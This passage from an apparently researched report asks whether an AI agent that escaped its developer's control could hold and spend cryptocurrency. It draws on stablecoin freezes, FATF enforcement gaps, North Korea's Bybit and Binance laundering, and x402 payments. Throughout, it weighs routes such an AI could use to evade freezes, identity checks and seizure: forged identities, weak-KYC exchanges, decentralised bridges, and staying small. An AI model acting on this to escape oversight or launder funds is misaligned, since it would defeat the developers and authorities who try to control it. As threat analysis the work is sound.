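In March 2026, the U.S. Treasury recommended that Congress consider a "hold law" to fill this gap. The law would protect financial firms that choose to hold digital assets briefly while they investigate suspected illegal activity. It would also apply to exchanges, but the Treasury thought it would be particularly useful for stablecoins. The Treasury also suggested that Congress consider consumer protections and transparency about when a firm has frozen an asset.

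The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. In July, Congress was still considering a wider bill on cryptocurrency markets, and Greytak and Burkhart were urging lawmakers to include faster responses to crime. The Treasury did not specify how long a hold could last, and Congress may not adopt the UK's limit of four business days, which covers ordinary payments.

A hold law would give firms more freedom to act against an AI accused of theft. It would help them less against an AI that had simply escaped its developer's control, unless they suspected a crime such as the unauthorised use of a company's computers. A firm that only guessed that a program owned a wallet would have no obvious protection for holding the funds.

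### Countries that have rules but do not enforce them

These controls work only where companies apply them. In its latest survey, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed laws to implement the travel rule, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 (60%, though FATF's summary says "almost half") had taken no enforcement or other supervisory action under those laws.

Licensing shows a similar gap. Of the 130 jurisdictions that neither ban cryptocurrency firms entirely nor plan to, 95 reported that they require a licence or registration, and 76 reported that they had issued one. Outside assessors reviewed 149 jurisdictions and judged that only 59 (40%) had satisfactory licensing requirements. The two groups of jurisdictions are not identical, so the figures don't prove that governments exaggerate, but the assessors' figure is better evidence of how well the rules work.

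FATF also examined exchanges that serve customers in countries where they have no office. Some lower their identity requirements to attract business, and some advise customers to disguise their location or give false information. Only 39 of 114 jurisdictions said they require certain foreign exchanges, as well as local ones, to get a licence.

A badly supervised exchange can still depend on a strict one. FATF describes foreign exchanges that pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed firms, then use those accounts to trade for many people. The licensed firm has checked the identity of its account holder but doesn't know who is behind each trade. An AI could be one of the hidden customers, but if the licensed firm discovered the arrangement and closed the account, the AI and the other customers might lose access to their money.

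Exchanges with weak identity checks are less attractive to an AI because they carry other risks. An exchange that never asks for a passport may also go bankrupt, steal its customers' coins or block withdrawals without explanation. A human customer might sue, but an AI would need a human to sue on its behalf.

An agent can avoid some of these problems by using decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts that swap one cryptocurrency for another without requiring an account. These contracts can't pay dollars into a bank account, so they are not off-ramps in the usual sense. Regulators have made little progress with decentralised services. In FATF's survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any that qualified for regulation, and only two had licensed or registered one.

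### Kiosks, brokers and private trades

Cryptocurrency kiosks are machines that let people buy or sell coins for cash. The U.S. Treasury reports that many operators don't comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and that scammers send victims to particular machines, probably to avoid operators with better controls. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,900 complaints involving kiosks, with losses of about $246.7 million, an average of about $22,600 per complaint.

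Those complaints mostly concern people who put cash into a machine, so they provide little evidence of how easily a criminal can take cash out. An AI couldn't do either by itself because somebody has to stand at the machine. It would need to trust that person with the money, or offer them a large enough share to make theft unattractive.

Unlicensed brokers and private buyers can also exchange coins for ordinary money. FATF's standards largely exclude direct transfers between self-custodied wallets, which FATF calls peer-to-peer transactions. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 called it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect data on them. FATF has tried to estimate the size of this market but could not give a reliable figure because data from different companies varied too much.

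Brokers often prefer stablecoins, according to the U.S. Treasury. An AI that sells ether to one may therefore have to swap it for USDT first, which gives Tether a chance to freeze the money. FATF describes a Cambodian financial conglomerate that tried to avoid this risk by issuing its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as immune to freezing. The conglomerate laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, and it launched the stablecoin after another issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group.

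The launch is evidence that freezes hurt criminals enough to make them look for an alternative, but not that the alternative worked well. A token that nobody can freeze is useful only if other people accept it at close to a dollar, and its holders have to trust the issuer to keep enough dollars to redeem it. An AI that switched to such a token would be exchanging the risk of a freeze for the risk that a criminal company wouldn't pay.

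### AI-forged identities

An AI could try to get past an exchange's identity check with a forged passport and a deepfake, a computer-generated face or voice that resembles a real person's. FATF reports that criminals have already used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews in recruitment scams. They gained their victims' trust, persuaded them to install malware or share access to their wallets, and stole more than $1 million, mostly in stablecoins.

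That case shows that deepfakes can deceive people in a video call, but not how often they deceive an exchange, which can examine the document, the face and the device separately. The U.S. Treasury describes software that checks whether a camera is filming a living person or a photo, mask or deepfake, and systems that look for unusual login behaviour. Neither the Treasury nor FATF gives the share of forged applications that succeed.

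The Treasury cites a FinCEN finding that about 1.6 million reports from financial institutions in 2021, or 42% of those filed, related to identity and involved $212 billion in suspicious activity. These reports covered everything from stolen passwords to false records, and they were filed before convincing AI forgeries were widely available. The finding is evidence that identity checks have long been a weak point, but it doesn't measure how much worse AI has made them.

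Digital identity documents could make forgery harder. EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by late 2026, and banks and cryptocurrency firms must accept it by late 2027. The credentials in a wallet can carry a cryptographic signature, which a forger can't reproduce by making a more convincing image. An AI could still use a credential that a person had lent or sold to it, or had failed to protect.

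An exchange that accepts a forged identity might still discover it later. Exchanges can review customers again, for example after an unusual deposit, so the AI would have to be able to repeat the deception. Automated trading would probably not look suspicious, because many ordinary customers use programs to trade.

### One million dollars held in three ways

Suppose an AI agent holds $1 million in bitcoin with its own private key. The police know the address and suspect that the money came from fraud. They can track the coins and ask exchanges to watch for them, but no company can freeze them at that address. To take the money, the police would have to find the key or the machine that signs with it.

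If the agent had $1 million in USDT or USDC instead, the police could ask the issuer to block the address. They would not need to know that the holder was an AI or find its server. The issuer could then destroy the tokens and create $1 million in new ones for the authorities.

If the agent kept $1 million in an exchange account, the exchange would hold the coins' private key instead of the agent. The exchange could suspend the account in moments and give investigators the name on it, its login history and the details of any linked bank account. A false name on the account wouldn't stop the exchange from freezing the money.

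| | Self-custodied bitcoin | Self-custodied stablecoin | Exchange balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Anyone can see the address and balance, but not the owner's name | Anyone can see the address and balance, but not the owner's name | The exchange, and authorities that make a legal request |
| Who can freeze it? | Nobody at the address, though an exchange can freeze it on arrival | The issuer | The exchange |
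| Who can reverse a payment? | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | The recipient, while the issuer can sometimes achieve a similar result by destroying and replacing tokens | The exchange, if the payment went to another of its customers and it still controls the money |
| Who can seize it? | Anyone who gets the key or controls the machine that signs | The issuer, or anyone who gets the key | Authorities, through an order to the exchange |

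Bitcoin gives the agent the most protection from companies and governments, but its price fluctuates. If bitcoin fell by 20%, the agent would lose $200,000 even if no one froze its funds. The stablecoin would normally keep its value, which matters to an agent with bills in dollars. This may be one reason nearly all the agent payments counted so far are in stablecoins, even though issuers can block them.

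The table also applies only if someone wants to intervene and knows where the money is. The police have to know an address before they can ask an issuer to block it. They might be able to find an exchange account with only a name, but not if the agent used an identity they didn't know about.

### Money that nobody flags

Records of freezes count only the money that companies stopped, so they leave out stolen coins that nobody reported, requests that arrived too late, and wallets that software should have flagged but didn't. Tether's total of frozen funds could rise because the company got better at catching criminals, because crime increased, or because one thief stole an unusually large sum.

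Greytak and Burkhart cite an estimate by TRM Labs, a tracing firm, that illicit cryptocurrency flows totaled $158 billion in 2025. The $2.24 billion that Tether froze over 12 months is about 1.4% of that. Tether may intercept a quite different share of criminal money, because the estimate covers many cryptocurrencies, the periods may not match, and flows can count the same money more than once. Still, most of what tracing firms consider illicit evidently moves without an issuer freezing it.

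These figures all concern money that someone has linked to a crime, and an AI's money may have no such link. If an agent earned USDC by writing reports for a lawful company, taint screening would not flag the tokens. None of the triggers in EMM Legal's list would apply either, because being a program is not one of them. The agent could keep the tokens and pay anyone who accepted them, and would face an identity check only if it tried to use a regulated firm.

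A developer who had lost control of the agent might ask the police or Circle, the stablecoin's issuer, to freeze its wallet. The developer would first have to find the wallet's address and then explain what law the agent had broken. If the agent had only been selling reports and paying for a server, Circle might reasonably want a court order.

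## What thieves managed to spend after large cryptocurrency thefts

After a very large theft, the victim publishes the thieves' addresses, tracing firms label them within hours, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers watch for the money. An AI spending modest, honest earnings would face far less scrutiny. If thieves can spend coins while being watched this closely, self-custody must protect a holder quite well, unless the thieves succeeded for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as government backing.

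### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, then the second-largest exchange by trading volume. McGrath (2025) reported in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* that the coins came from one of the company's offline Ethereum wallets. The hackers had tampered with the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff themselves signed away control of the wallet. This let the hackers take the coins without copying the key, which is hard to do when a key is kept offline.

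Five days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. The thieves had taken ether and some tokens that represent ether, and they quickly turned the tokens into ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. By 4 March they had swapped 83% of the ether for bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who published running counts of where the money was:

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost to view | Frozen |
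|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

Applied to a total of $1.4 billion, the April percentages mean that investigators could still follow about $960 million and had lost track of about $386 million, while about $54 million was frozen.

The share of the money that investigators had lost track of fell by more than half in March, presumably because they picked up trails again, and then more than tripled in a month. A single snapshot of a laundering operation is therefore of little use. Traceable funds also aren't necessarily recoverable. By April most of the money was bitcoin, spread over more than 35,000 wallets that anyone could watch but only the thieves could spend from.

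It is unclear how much of the money North Korea has spent. BeInCrypto's *North Korea cashes out billions in stolen crypto* reports that Russian intermediaries helped cash out about $60 million of it, or roughly 4%. The $386 million that investigators had lost track of by April may include other coins that the thieves had sold, but some of it may still have been in unidentified wallets. The traceable coins have had more than a year and a half to move since then, so the total cashed out could now be much higher than either figure.

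Later news covers only parts of the stolen funds. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group, a common name for the country's hackers, and had obtained a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets. The injunction has no effect on bitcoin whose keys North Korea holds.

In October an investigator known as ZachXBT described posing as a client of a laundering ring linked to Lazarus. He put up $349,700 to do so, according to *ZachXBT Spent $350K Undercover to Trap Lazarus Launderers* (Chowdhary, 2026). The operation exposed a group of addresses holding more than $12 million from the Bybit theft and led to a freeze of 442,000 USDT, which was under 4% of the money he found and not much more than he had put up.

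### Why North Korea needs brokers

Few sellers of the things North Korea's government wants will accept bitcoin, and sanctions keep the government out of ordinary banks. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea, reports in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from Bybit. According to the report, the country relies on its own nationals abroad and on foreign helpers in China, Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates to turn the coins into ordinary money.

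The most important helpers are over-the-counter brokers, dealers who buy coins directly from a seller instead of matching orders on an exchange. The monitoring team found that North Korea relied heavily on such brokers in China, and it profiled six of them. It also found that at least 15 Chinese banks had handled money from the country's thefts or from its computer programmers working abroad under false identities. The banks may not have known, because a broker who pays out from an ordinary account looks like any other customer.

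Brokers are useful because they have the bank account, legal identity and supply of cash that the thief lacks. According to the U.S. Treasury, launderers try to break the visible link between the theft and the stablecoins they hand over, partly so that the broker can deny knowing where the coins came from. Mixing and swapping therefore slow down investigators and also make the coins acceptable to a broker who has something to lose.

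North Korea has sometimes spent cryptocurrency without first converting it to ordinary money. The monitoring team reports that North Korean officials used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into munitions. These deals are important evidence about an AI's potential independence because they show that large buyers and sellers can trade physical goods without a bank. But the deals still depended on officials to negotiate with a supplier and arrange delivery.

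### Moving between blockchains

Thieves rarely leave stolen funds on the blockchain where the theft took place. They can swap one cryptocurrency for another, or use a bridge, which takes in coins on one blockchain and pays out coins on another. When a thief exchanges ether for bitcoin, Bitcoin's ledger doesn't record the ether payment, so an investigator has to match the two transactions by amount and time, or use the bridge's records where these are public.

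The U.S. Treasury counted about $1.6 billion in deposits from mixers into more than 50 bridges since May 2020. Withdrawals from those bridges in the two largest stablecoins alone exceeded $37.4 billion over the same period, so money that came straight from a mixer was a small part of the traffic. The $1.6 billion is a poor measure of the total stolen money that crossed bridges, because thieves often skip the mixer or use one only after crossing. Thieves moved most of the Bybit ether to Bitcoin within two weeks, for instance.

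More than $900 million of the $1.6 billion went into a single bridge. The Treasury doesn't name the bridge, but says it faced scrutiny for failing to stop North Korean swaps after a theft. That description fits THORChain, a decentralised exchange that trades coins across blockchains and that handled most of the ether stolen from Bybit. Independent operators run THORChain, and a few of them voted to halt ether trading during the laundering, but others reversed the vote within minutes.

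Unlike Tornado Cash, which runs on immutable contracts, THORChain has operators who can stop trades if enough of them agree, but they chose not to. In October 2026 the FBI urged THORChain not to help the thieves who had just robbed Binance, yet by late November it was among the services they were using, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). An AI could probably use it too to change ether into bitcoin, and would attract far less attention than the Binance thieves.

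### What laundering costs in time and money

Chainalysis estimated in December 2025 that North Korea usually takes about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a big theft. The estimate covers only activity visible on public ledgers, not when a broker paid out or when anyone spent the money. Some coins take far longer, as the $12 million that ZachXBT found shows.

The swaps themselves are cheap. In the ten days or so after the Bybit theft, THORChain handled about $5.9 billion in trades for all its users and earned around $5.5 million in fees, less than 0.1%. Selling a lot at once is what costs money. Many decentralised exchanges keep a pool of two coins and set the price by how much of each is left. If a pool holds *X* dollars of a stablecoin and *Y* dollars' worth of ether, a seller who puts in *s* dollars of the stablecoin receives ether worth

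*Y* × *s* ÷ (*X* + *s*),

before fees and at the starting price. Suppose the pool has $50 million of each. A seller with $50,000 gets about $49,950 worth of ether and loses 0.1%. A seller with $50 million gets $25 million worth and loses half. Splitting the sale among many pools reduces the loss, and so does waiting for other traders to refill them, but waiting gives an issuer time to freeze whatever is left.

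Brokers also charge a fee, which they negotiate privately with the seller. If a thief makes three swaps at 0.5% each and then pays a broker 10%, the thief keeps 0.995³ × 0.9, or about 89%. With a broker who takes 30%, the share falls to 69%. A thief can bear these fees more easily than an honest earner can, because the coins cost the thief so little to acquire. An AI agent that had spent $168 on computing to earn $200 would make about $9 with the first broker and lose about $30 with the second.

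Brokers also limit how fast thieves can cash out. If North Korea's brokers could exchange $10 million of cryptocurrency for cash each day, $2.4 billion would take them 240 days. An AI agent that needed a few hundred dollars a week would not reach this limit, though it would still have to find a broker willing to handle such small sums.

### How police got the Bitfinex keys

In August 2016 a hacker stole 119,754 bitcoin, worth about $72 million, from the exchange Bitfinex and moved them to an outside wallet. Over the next five years, about 25,000 of those coins left that wallet and passed through a long series of accounts and services. The U.S. Treasury uses the case as an example of combining laundering techniques, because the hacker put stolen coins through several darknet markets as well as mixers.

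The rest, about 94,600 bitcoin, stayed where it was. Anyone could see it on the blockchain, but only someone with the private keys could move it. US investigators obtained a warrant for the online accounts of Ilya Lichtenstein, a New York technology entrepreneur, and found an encrypted file in his cloud storage. They decrypted it at the end of January 2022 and found a list of about 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The investigators used the keys to move the coins to a government wallet, and arrested Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, a week later. By then the bitcoin was worth about $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein later admitted to the hack and was sentenced to five years in prison. Morgan was sentenced to 18 months for helping to launder the proceeds.

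The couple's purchases were modest by comparison. They converted some of the money into gold coins and spent a little on gift cards, including one for Walmart. At least one exchange froze accounts when the holder didn't answer questions about identity.

Some of the 94,600 coins may have stayed unspent because the couple were patient, and some because they could not find a safe way to sell. The coins were worth about $57 million at the time of the theft, and their value rose more than sixtyfold while they lay unspent. But the delay also gave tracing firms and police five years to improve, and police seized all 94,600 coins.

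In a similar case, James Zhong stole more than 50,000 bitcoin from the darknet market Silk Road in 2012 and kept nearly all of it for nine years. In November 2021, police searching his house in Georgia found the private keys in a floor safe and on a small computer hidden in a popcorn tin.

In both cases the police found a copy of the key. No company froze anything at the thieves' addresses, and nobody broke Bitcoin's cryptography. An agent that makes its own payments would be more exposed to this kind of search than Zhong was, because it can't sign payments while its only key is stored in a tin, and the computer it signs from often belongs to a company that complies with warrants. Sealed hardware would make the key harder to extract, but the police could still seize the machine.

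### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took over four times as much from Binance as they had from Bybit. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor and points to a compromise of the system that signed payments from Binance's internet-connected wallets. The Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that the thieves emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly in about 20 minutes.

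The coins stolen from Binance included many stablecoins, unlike those stolen from Bybit. Tether began freezing coins 37 minutes after the main sweep, starting with 971 million USDT, and Circle followed three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The thieves were left with more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion.

The thieves had over half an hour to sell the USDT but didn't. This may be partly because they reacted slowly, but the way liquidity pools set prices suggests that nobody could have sold nearly a billion dollars' worth that quickly without losing much of its value.

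By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That was about 46% of the stolen funds less than four weeks after the theft, compared with under 4% for Bybit after two months. Prosecutors had also asked a court for permanent title to more than $1.1 billion. Casiano (2026), in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, reports that they sought USDC, a kind of coin that an issuer can freeze while a court decides.

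The thieves were slower to launder the rest than they had been after Bybit. On 22 November, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and $149 million in bitcoin had gone to coinjoins, joint transactions that blur who paid whom. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites these figures from Elliptic. So after 24 days the thieves had tried to hide only about 6% of what they could still spend. Having so much to sell may have held them back, or they may have been waiting for the attention to fade. A few days later, AsiaOne reported that they were moving closer to cashing out.

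These sums leave about $1 billion of the original $6.36 billion unexplained. Falling prices, losses on hurried sales and differences in how the tracing firms classed coins could each account for part of it. Binance has not confirmed how much it has recovered, so the $2.9 billion is not a confirmed figure for money returned.

Waiting may not help thieves much. One hacker waited two months before starting to deposit a stolen $270 million into Tornado Cash in November, and observers still noticed the deposits.

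### How an AI compares with these thieves

North Korea's greatest advantage is that, as a state, it can shelter its hackers from arrest and refuse to hand over their computers. That is why the FBI could not get the keys after the Bybit theft, even though it named the unit responsible within days. An AI on a rented server has no such protection. If investigators could follow its payments to the server company, they could have the machine switched off or searched, as they searched Lichtenstein's cloud account.

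North Korea also has staff, including brokers and bankers who handle the money and, by the monitoring team's count, between 1,000 and 1,500 North Korean programmers working in China alone. An AI could write to a broker as fluently as any of them, in any language, but it would have more trouble making sure that the broker paid. A broker who cheated North Korea would lose a customer with billions to launder and make a dangerous enemy, but might face no consequences for cheating an anonymous program. The AI also couldn't be sure who its broker was. ZachXBT infiltrated a laundering ring by posing as a customer, and police could as easily pose as brokers.

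Fear of arrest would constrain an AI less than it constrained Lichtenstein and Morgan, who had careers and a home in New York and put them at risk every time they tried to sell coins. An AI could try a hundred exchanges and lose only the deposits they froze. This advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because the brokers, freelancers and server owners the AI dealt with would still fear arrest. North Korea's hackers also have little reason to fear arrest, but they still depend on people who do.

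An AI would probably be quicker than human thieves, since it could sell stolen stablecoins within seconds, without needing to rest or consult anyone. That speed could determine whether it kept $50,000, but the liquidity pools would still be too small to absorb a sale of $1 billion.

It is harder to judge how long an AI could wait before spending stolen coins. A program doesn't get bored or greedy and needn't show off its wealth, but it has to pay for a computer. At the $168 a week in Qu and colleagues' example, running for the five and a half years that the Bitfinex coins lay untouched would cost about $48,000. An agent with a small clean income could cover that and leave the stolen coins alone. An agent with no other money would have to start spending them at once, while people were watching them. An agent could also store the key and stop running, but it would then depend on someone else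 to restart it.

The monitoring team says that North Korea uses its stolen coins for its weapons programmes, which need goods that come by ship from suppliers who want to be paid in ordinary money. An AI has no use for goods such as copper. If it can buy what it needs from sellers who take cryptocurrency, it can avoid using brokers, which is the stage at which North Korea depends most on other people.

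An AI that stole a few thousand dollars might well have an easier time than these thieves, since it could swap the coins quickly and would never need cash. One that stole hundreds of millions would be worse off than North Korea, because it would have the same difficulty selling the coins and be watched by the same people, but would have no friendly territory or trusted brokers.

### Thefts that never make the news

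All of this evidence comes from a handful of famous solved cases, which are not typical and make laundering look harder than it is. Court papers describe the Bitfinex and Silk Road thieves in detail because the police caught them. A thief who cashed out $200,000 in 2017, bought a flat and was never caught would have left no such record.

The largest thefts are misleading in the other direction. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, writes that North Korea is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size, so these cases mainly show what one well-organised state can do. An ordinary criminal would probably do worse with the same coins, and the success of North Korea's brokers is little evidence that anyone else could hire them.

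The totals are also uncertain. The monitoring team counted only thefts that it could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, and says the true figure for 2024 may be higher. Attribution relies largely on similarities between thefts. TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft on the day it happened, partly because it resembled earlier ones. A different group that copied those methods might mislead investigators for a while. Tracing firms also sell their services to the companies and governments that read these reports, so they have a reason to publicise the coins they can follow.

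The largest gap in this evidence, as it applies to an AI, is that every coin in these cases was stolen. Case reports can't show how often people spend honestly earned coins without trouble, because trouble-free spending doesn't lead to a case report.

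## Buying computing power and labour directly with cryptocurrency

Investigators often watch the off-ramps, where coins are exchanged for ordinary money, because they assume coins are of little use until then. That makes sense for thieves who want to buy houses or missiles, but an AI mainly needs computing power and data, and occasionally a person to do a job for it. If it can buy these from sellers who take stablecoins, it may never need an exchange account. Marino and Juels suggest that the growing popularity of stablecoins may limit the need for exchanges as off-ramps.

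### Paying for a web request with x402

The most widely used standard for such purchases is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that web standards had long included but websites rarely used. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced in July that a new foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, had taken over x402.

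Suppose an agent wants weather data that costs a tenth of a cent:

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server returns code 402, along with the price and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a permission to move that amount of USDC to the seller, and repeats the request with the permission attached.
4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, checks the signature and submits the payment.
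5. The server sends the data.

The facilitator pays the network fee, so the agent doesn't need any ether. The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't change the payment without making the signature invalid. According to Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, the buyer needs only a wallet, not an account or login. An AI with its own private key meets that requirement as well as a person does.

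Facilitators can still turn a buyer away. Coinbase runs one that declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and it has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million. But Coinbase points out that anyone can run a facilitator and that sellers can do without one. An AI that failed Coinbase's screening would lose some suppliers but could keep buying from others.

### AP2 and proof of a human's permission

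A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the agent's user wanted the goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with "mandates", signed records of what the user has allowed.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user confirms the instruction, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs an "open" mandate containing these conditions. Once the agent finds suitable tickets, the mandate becomes "closed", which ties it to one order and one amount. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body now developing the standard, describes a separate mandate for the payment, covering the amount, timing and method. A shop that has doubts about an order can require the user to return and confirm it.

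An AI acting without a human has no user to do any of this. It could create a key and sign a mandate for itself, but the company that supplies the card or other means of payment must check that the AI has permission to use it. For card payments, a bank will normally have already identified the cardholder.

AP2 can also work with x402 payments. If sellers began to insist on an AP2 mandate for them, an AI without a sponsor could lose suppliers that now require only a valid signature. This is not close to happening, because *SoK* found no widely adopted working version of AP2 in early 2026, when x402 already had early users.

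### How much agents really buy

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a Chainalysis count of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. The running total rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later. Developers give agents a budget in USDC, which the agents spend on computing power, live web data, software tools and help from stronger AI models. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, and the fee for a card payment that small can exceed the price of the service.

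Most of these payments may not be purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, the study EconoTimes described, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced who had funded the wallets behind nearly 137 million Base payments. In 21% of the payments, the money went straight back to the payer or circulated in a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside. Three wallets that paid almost nobody but themselves made about a fifth of all the payments, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

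Such traffic is cheap to produce because facilitators pay the fees, which Ling and colleagues put at about $356,000 for all the payments in their study. Some of the internal payments may reflect real sales, since a company that runs wallets for its customers would leave a similar pattern. The researchers therefore give a wide range for independent trade, from $188,000 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to sellers in the main public catalogue from buyers with no detectable link to them, while the upper figure includes all payments that could not be proved fictitious.

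Even a real purchase may come from an ordinary script that contains no AI. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, removed suspicious traffic and then estimated how much of the rest came from agents. Its strict test counted only payers that spent small, varying amounts over several months and had either registered publicly as agents or bought from more than one seller. An AI that paid one host the same price every hour would fail this test, so the estimate could miss agents that pay to keep themselves running.

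Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* also gives an adjusted total for x402. Bitquery, a blockchain data firm, counted all payments with the same technical form as x402 payments on five blockchains in August 2026.

| Count | Period | Total value | Narrower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million in independent trade |
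| Hodge | From May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million by agents |
| Visa | From May 2025 | $15.0 million after adjustment | None |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | About $57,000 by agents on Base and Polygon |

Nearly nine tenths of Bitquery's $2.6 billion went through a single bridge. Bitquery's figure for agents is still several times higher than Hodge's $5,000 to $11,000 a month, but both are tiny. Anchorage Digital's total of $73 million in agent payments may include a lot of the same internal traffic.

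Chainalysis did find signs of more regular use. Half of new wallets now make their first payment within 18 minutes of receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025, and about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Both developers who rely on their agents and an operator moving money among a group of wallets would produce this pattern.

The low volumes show that agents buy little at present, but whether an AI with money could buy what it needed depends on the sellers.

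### Who sells computing power for coins

An agent looking for x402 sellers will find many listings but few working businesses. In June 2026, Coinbase's public catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base, but these led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites in the listings, 52% returned a live request for payment.

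Most x402 sellers offer access to a service, such as a database or somebody else's AI model, rather than a whole computer. Xu argues that agents can't depend on centralised cloud companies to rent machines, because these companies require human payment methods. Xu proposes a market in which owners list their graphics processors on a blockchain, agents bid from their own wallets, and smart contracts handle allocation and payment.

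Phala, the network that Spore.fun's agents used, already rents out machines for cryptocurrency. In a market made up of many small owners, no single company checks every customer's identity, although each owner may be able to refuse a customer.

It is less clear whether these markets offer good value. Allen and colleagues complain that companies in this field have focused on showing that decentralised networks can train large models, and that rigorous cost comparisons with centralised providers are still missing.

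An agent couldn't run the strongest models on rented hardware, because their developers don't publish the weights. It would have to buy access to these models from the developer or a reseller.

### The cost of a week's computing

The model in Qu and colleagues' example costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. Suppose the agent also makes 1,000 data requests a day at a tenth of a cent each. That adds $7 a week, for a total of $175. One agent reportedly earned $200 in a good week, which would leave $25 after these costs. x402 suits an agent on this budget because it lets the agent pay for requests one at a time.

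Now suppose the agent wants to run a large model with public weights on its own rented machine. If that takes eight high-end processors at $3 an hour each, the bill is

8 × $3 × 168 hours = $4,032 a week,

or about $17,500 a month. The price is only illustrative, but at anything close to it, this one agent would spend more than Hodge's estimate for all the agents on three blockchains together.

Training a frontier model would cost far more. At the same price per processor, 100,000 processors would cost $300,000 an hour. The $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, some of which was fictitious, would pay for about six days.

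### Hiring people

An agent can find a freelancer by email and pay in USDC without an exchange account. A freelance platform that requires identity documents would be harder to use, because the agent would need a false identity or a human's account.

In either case, the worker may fear that an anonymous client won't pay, and the agent can't sue if the work never arrives. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, addresses both problems with a smart contract. The client puts the fee into the contract, the worker submits the result, and an evaluator decides whether the contract should release the money. According to *SoK*, the people who proposed the standard cited more than $3 million in deals that agents had made with each other without such protection, though nobody has audited that figure.

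The contract still depends on the evaluator being competent and honest. Another program can check whether code works, but it would have more difficulty confirming that somebody had delivered a parcel or repaired a machine.

Hiring people is also expensive compared with buying data. A single $40 job would leave the agent in the previous example with a $15 loss for the week. Each worker is a potential witness who may have kept the agent's messages and may know what it was trying to do.

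### The supplier's own bank

The freelancer has to buy groceries, and the server company has to pay for electricity, chips and staff. Most of those sellers want ordinary money, so the coins usually still reach an off-ramp, but the supplier takes them there.

AsterPay's *What is an x402 facilitator?* advertises a service that converts a seller's USDC into euros through licensed partners and sends them to the seller's bank account. The seller would pass an identity check as an ordinary business, but nobody in the process has to identify the AI agent making the payment.

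An exchange that screens the supplier's deposits may still ask about coins with a suspicious history, and it is more likely to do so if the agent is a large customer. Suppose a host deposits $50,000 a month. An agent spending $168 a week accounts for about 1.5% of that, so even if all its coins were stolen, they might not push the host's deposits over the exchange's limit for tainted funds. An agent spending $17,500 a month accounts for 35%, which would give the host a strong reason to drop it. The host could do this by switching off the agent's machine, which it can identify and the exchange cannot.

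Very small payments may escape attention altogether. Hodge warns that they fall below nearly every threshold for value while exceeding nearly every threshold for the number of payments, so controls designed for human customers miss them.

If more businesses accepted stablecoins, suppliers would have less to convert. If every business in the chain could pay half its costs in stablecoins, then out of each dollar the agent spent, the host would pass on 50 cents without converting it, the host's suppliers would pass on 25 cents, and their suppliers 12.5 cents. Most of the dollar would still pass through an off-ramp within three steps. Half also seems far more than is realistic at present, since Allen and colleagues say cryptocurrency lacks significant traction in payments.

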